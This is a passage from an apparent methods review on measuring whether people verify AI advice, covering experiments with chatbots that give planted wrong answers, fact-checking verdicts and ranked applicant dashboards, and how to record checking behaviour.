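The students with only ChatGPT could not open websites, so the table does not show that they were less willing to check. Ma and colleagues gave them credit for trying to compare sources if they asked ChatGPT for another source, but this does not test the answer independently of ChatGPT. The share of looking time spent on source information also depends on how often that information was on the screen. Dividing the time spent looking at it by the time it was visible, instead of by all looking time, would help to distinguish students who ignored sources from those who had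 none to look at.

"Source information" mostly meant signs of where a claim came from, such as the publisher, the date and the web address. The main text of a web page was a separate area, so a student could score higher on this measure by glancing at every web address than by spending a minute reading the relevant rule. The main text matters more for a study of whether people catch errors.

Among the 64 students who could search the web, those who compared independent sources scored higher on the second task, but the number of source clicks did not predict scores once the analysis accounted for comparison. This supports recording more than clicks. However, the link between comparison and scores may come partly from the grading, which also marked the quality of the sources. ChatGPT generated its answers live, so the researchers had not planted an error at a known place, and a student who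 revised an answer may have corrected a mistake, improved the wording or introduced a mistake.

### When checking confirms the wrong answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled the errors by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and making three of the six answers wrong. Participants could search anywhere, and a browser extension logged the web addresses they visited. Most participants did the same thing on every question, with 82 always visiting at least one website that was not an AI tool and 63 never visiting one.

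Visiting more of these websites did not predict more correct answers, which may be because of how the questions were chosen. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009, but the chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia created a legal basis for internet access. Someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to support the chatbot. In a log of web addresses, that visit would count as a check, even though the page made the error harder to catch.

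Visits to other AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, showed a different pattern. People who used these tools more than others did gave more correct answers overall, but individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used them more than usual. If consulting another AI tool caught errors, one would expect each person to be more accurate on those questions. The people who used these tools more may have been better at the task already. But people may also consult more tools when a question is hard, which would hide a real benefit.

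Yazan and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's style. People agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm and enthusiastic, but its style had no detectable effect on whether they consulted other sources. A study that recorded only visits to other sources would have missed the effect on agreement.

Warren and colleagues found a large difference between groups in how often participants opened the evidence, but no matching difference in their decisions. Of the participants who received no explanation of the AI system's verdicts, 83% opened both evidence documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Yet participants without explanations accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, while the other groups accepted 32% and 39%. Participants with explanations may have learned enough from the explanation and one document, or those without explanations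 may have opened documents without reading them closely.

Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Under the original question, opening a document might have been part of ordinary research instead of a check on the AI's advice. A disadvantage of the new question is that participants can ask for more research without having found anything wrong.

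When people can look anywhere, the researcher can't list every source in advance, but they can still decide what information would expose a planted error. For the headphones, that information is any current statement of the 14-day limit, whether the employee finds it through the chatbot's link, a search or a printed manual. The researcher saves a copy of each page that participants visit. Two people who don't know the participants' final answers then code whether the page contradicts the chatbot, supports it or doesn't settle the question. They should code only the part of the page that the participant had on screen.

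A browser extension can't record checks that people make on a phone or by asking a colleague. In a laboratory, the researcher can avoid this gap by providing a fixed collection of pages, some of which support the wrong answer. This makes the task less realistic but gives every participant the same evidence.

### Ranked lists

A recruiter who chooses from a ranked list can select an applicant who does not meet the requirements or miss a good one whom the system has ranked too low. Checking the applicants at the top can reveal the unqualified ones, but the recruiter has to check further down to find good applicants ranked too low.

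Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, built two kinds of error into an experiment with 93 people, most of them psychology students. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. A dashboard rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

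The software recorded time, clicks and pages visited at each level of the dashboard. Participants who visited more profile pages chose more of the five suitable applicants, with correlations of .42 in the first task and .36 in the second. The correlations were .49 and .34 for visits to the more detailed pages behind each profile.

This does not establish that making people click more would improve their choices. As in the prescribing experiment, the people who checked more may also have been more careful. Someone who noticed one error may have opened more pages to look for others, so that catching the error caused the clicks. The totals also don't show whether a participant opened the profiles of the three misjudged applicants.

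Suppose the underrated applicant is ranked eighth out of ten. One recruiter opens five pages for each of the top six applicants, and another opens one page for every applicant. The first recruiter cannot have found the underrated applicant despite visiting 30 pages, while the second may have done so after visiting only ten. A better measure than the number of pages visited would record, for each misjudged applicant, whether the participant opened the page that showed the error.

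Kupfer and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to different instructions, which is a better test of cause and effect. One group was told that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. In the first task, these participants visited an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. They chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five, compared with 4.10, but this difference was not significant. Telling another group that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking or selections.

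Neither task showed a significant improvement, but the results are compatible both with no benefit from extra checking and with a benefit as large as the correlation in the first task suggests. If that correlation were entirely causal, seven extra pages would lead to about 0.25 more correct selections. The observed gain was 0.29 (95% confidence interval about −0.12 to 0.70). In the second task, the warned group visited about six more detailed pages than the control group but chose 0.07 fewer suitable applicants (interval about −0.46 to 0.31). Detecting a gain of 0.25 would take about 150 people per group, and these groups had 28 and 33. A harder task would also help, because participants who already choose more than four of five suitable applicants have little room to improve.

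Time on the ranking page should not count as checking. Kupfer and colleagues showed some participants a single percentage for each applicant and others three separate ratings. In the first task, participants with the single percentage spent 106 seconds on the ranking page, and those with three ratings spent 181 seconds. The extra time may simply reflect that they had more advice to read. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they used the deeper levels.

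People tend to read any list from the top, so even a record of which profiles they opened can be misleading. Recruiters who open the first five applications and ignore the rest may trust the ranking, or they may have run out of time. The researcher can give another group the same applicants in random order, without scores. If that group also opens mostly the first five, the pattern is not evidence of reliance on the aid.

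For a long list, checking a sample can be sufficient. Suppose a system recommends ten of 200 applicants, and ten of the other 190 deserved to be on the shortlist. A recruiter who opens 20 of the 190 applications at random has about a 68% chance of opening at least one of those ten. Whether this is enough depends on how serious it is to miss a deserving applicant. Opening the 20 applications just below the cut-off might find more applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist, but it would not reveal one whom the system had ranked 150th because it did not recognise their degree.

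### What carries over from separate gauges

For images, generated text and ranked lists, the researcher still needs wrong advice with known evidence against it, and should count only checks made before the decision. A comparison group without the aid is even more useful here, because if no list of necessary sources exists, the researcher can still measure how much less people search with the aid than without it. However, people may not search enough without the aid either.

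The scheduling problem also remains, because none of the three studies tested a first failure after a long run of correct advice. Taib and colleagues' AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, Yazan and colleagues' chatbot on half the questions, and Kupfer and colleagues' dashboard on three of every ten applicants. Building a chatbot that gives 19 correct answers before its first error would be as easy as building one that is wrong half the time.

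The proportion of necessary sources opened does not apply to images, generated text or ranked lists. For generated text and ranked lists, the closest substitute is whether the person reached the evidence against a particular error. For an image, it is whether the person fixated the missed cancer or examined the tissue under a false mark.

Covering the evidence until the person clicks on it works well for documents and applicants' profiles, which people normally have to open anyway. It would disrupt a radiologist's search of an X-ray, because radiologists use peripheral vision to decide where to look next. A gaze-contingent display that hid everything outside a small circle would cause the same problem.

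The surprise question about what the person saw has to change with the kind of evidence. After a shop employee accepts the wrong return period, the researcher can ask which limit the policy gave for opened headphones. After a radiologist clears an image that contains a cancer, the researcher can ask them to point to the areas they considered suspicious but rejected. If the cancer is among those areas, the radiologist saw it and rejected it. If it isn't, and the gaze record shows several seconds on that spot, the radiologist may have looked without recognising anything unusual or dismissed it too quickly to remember.
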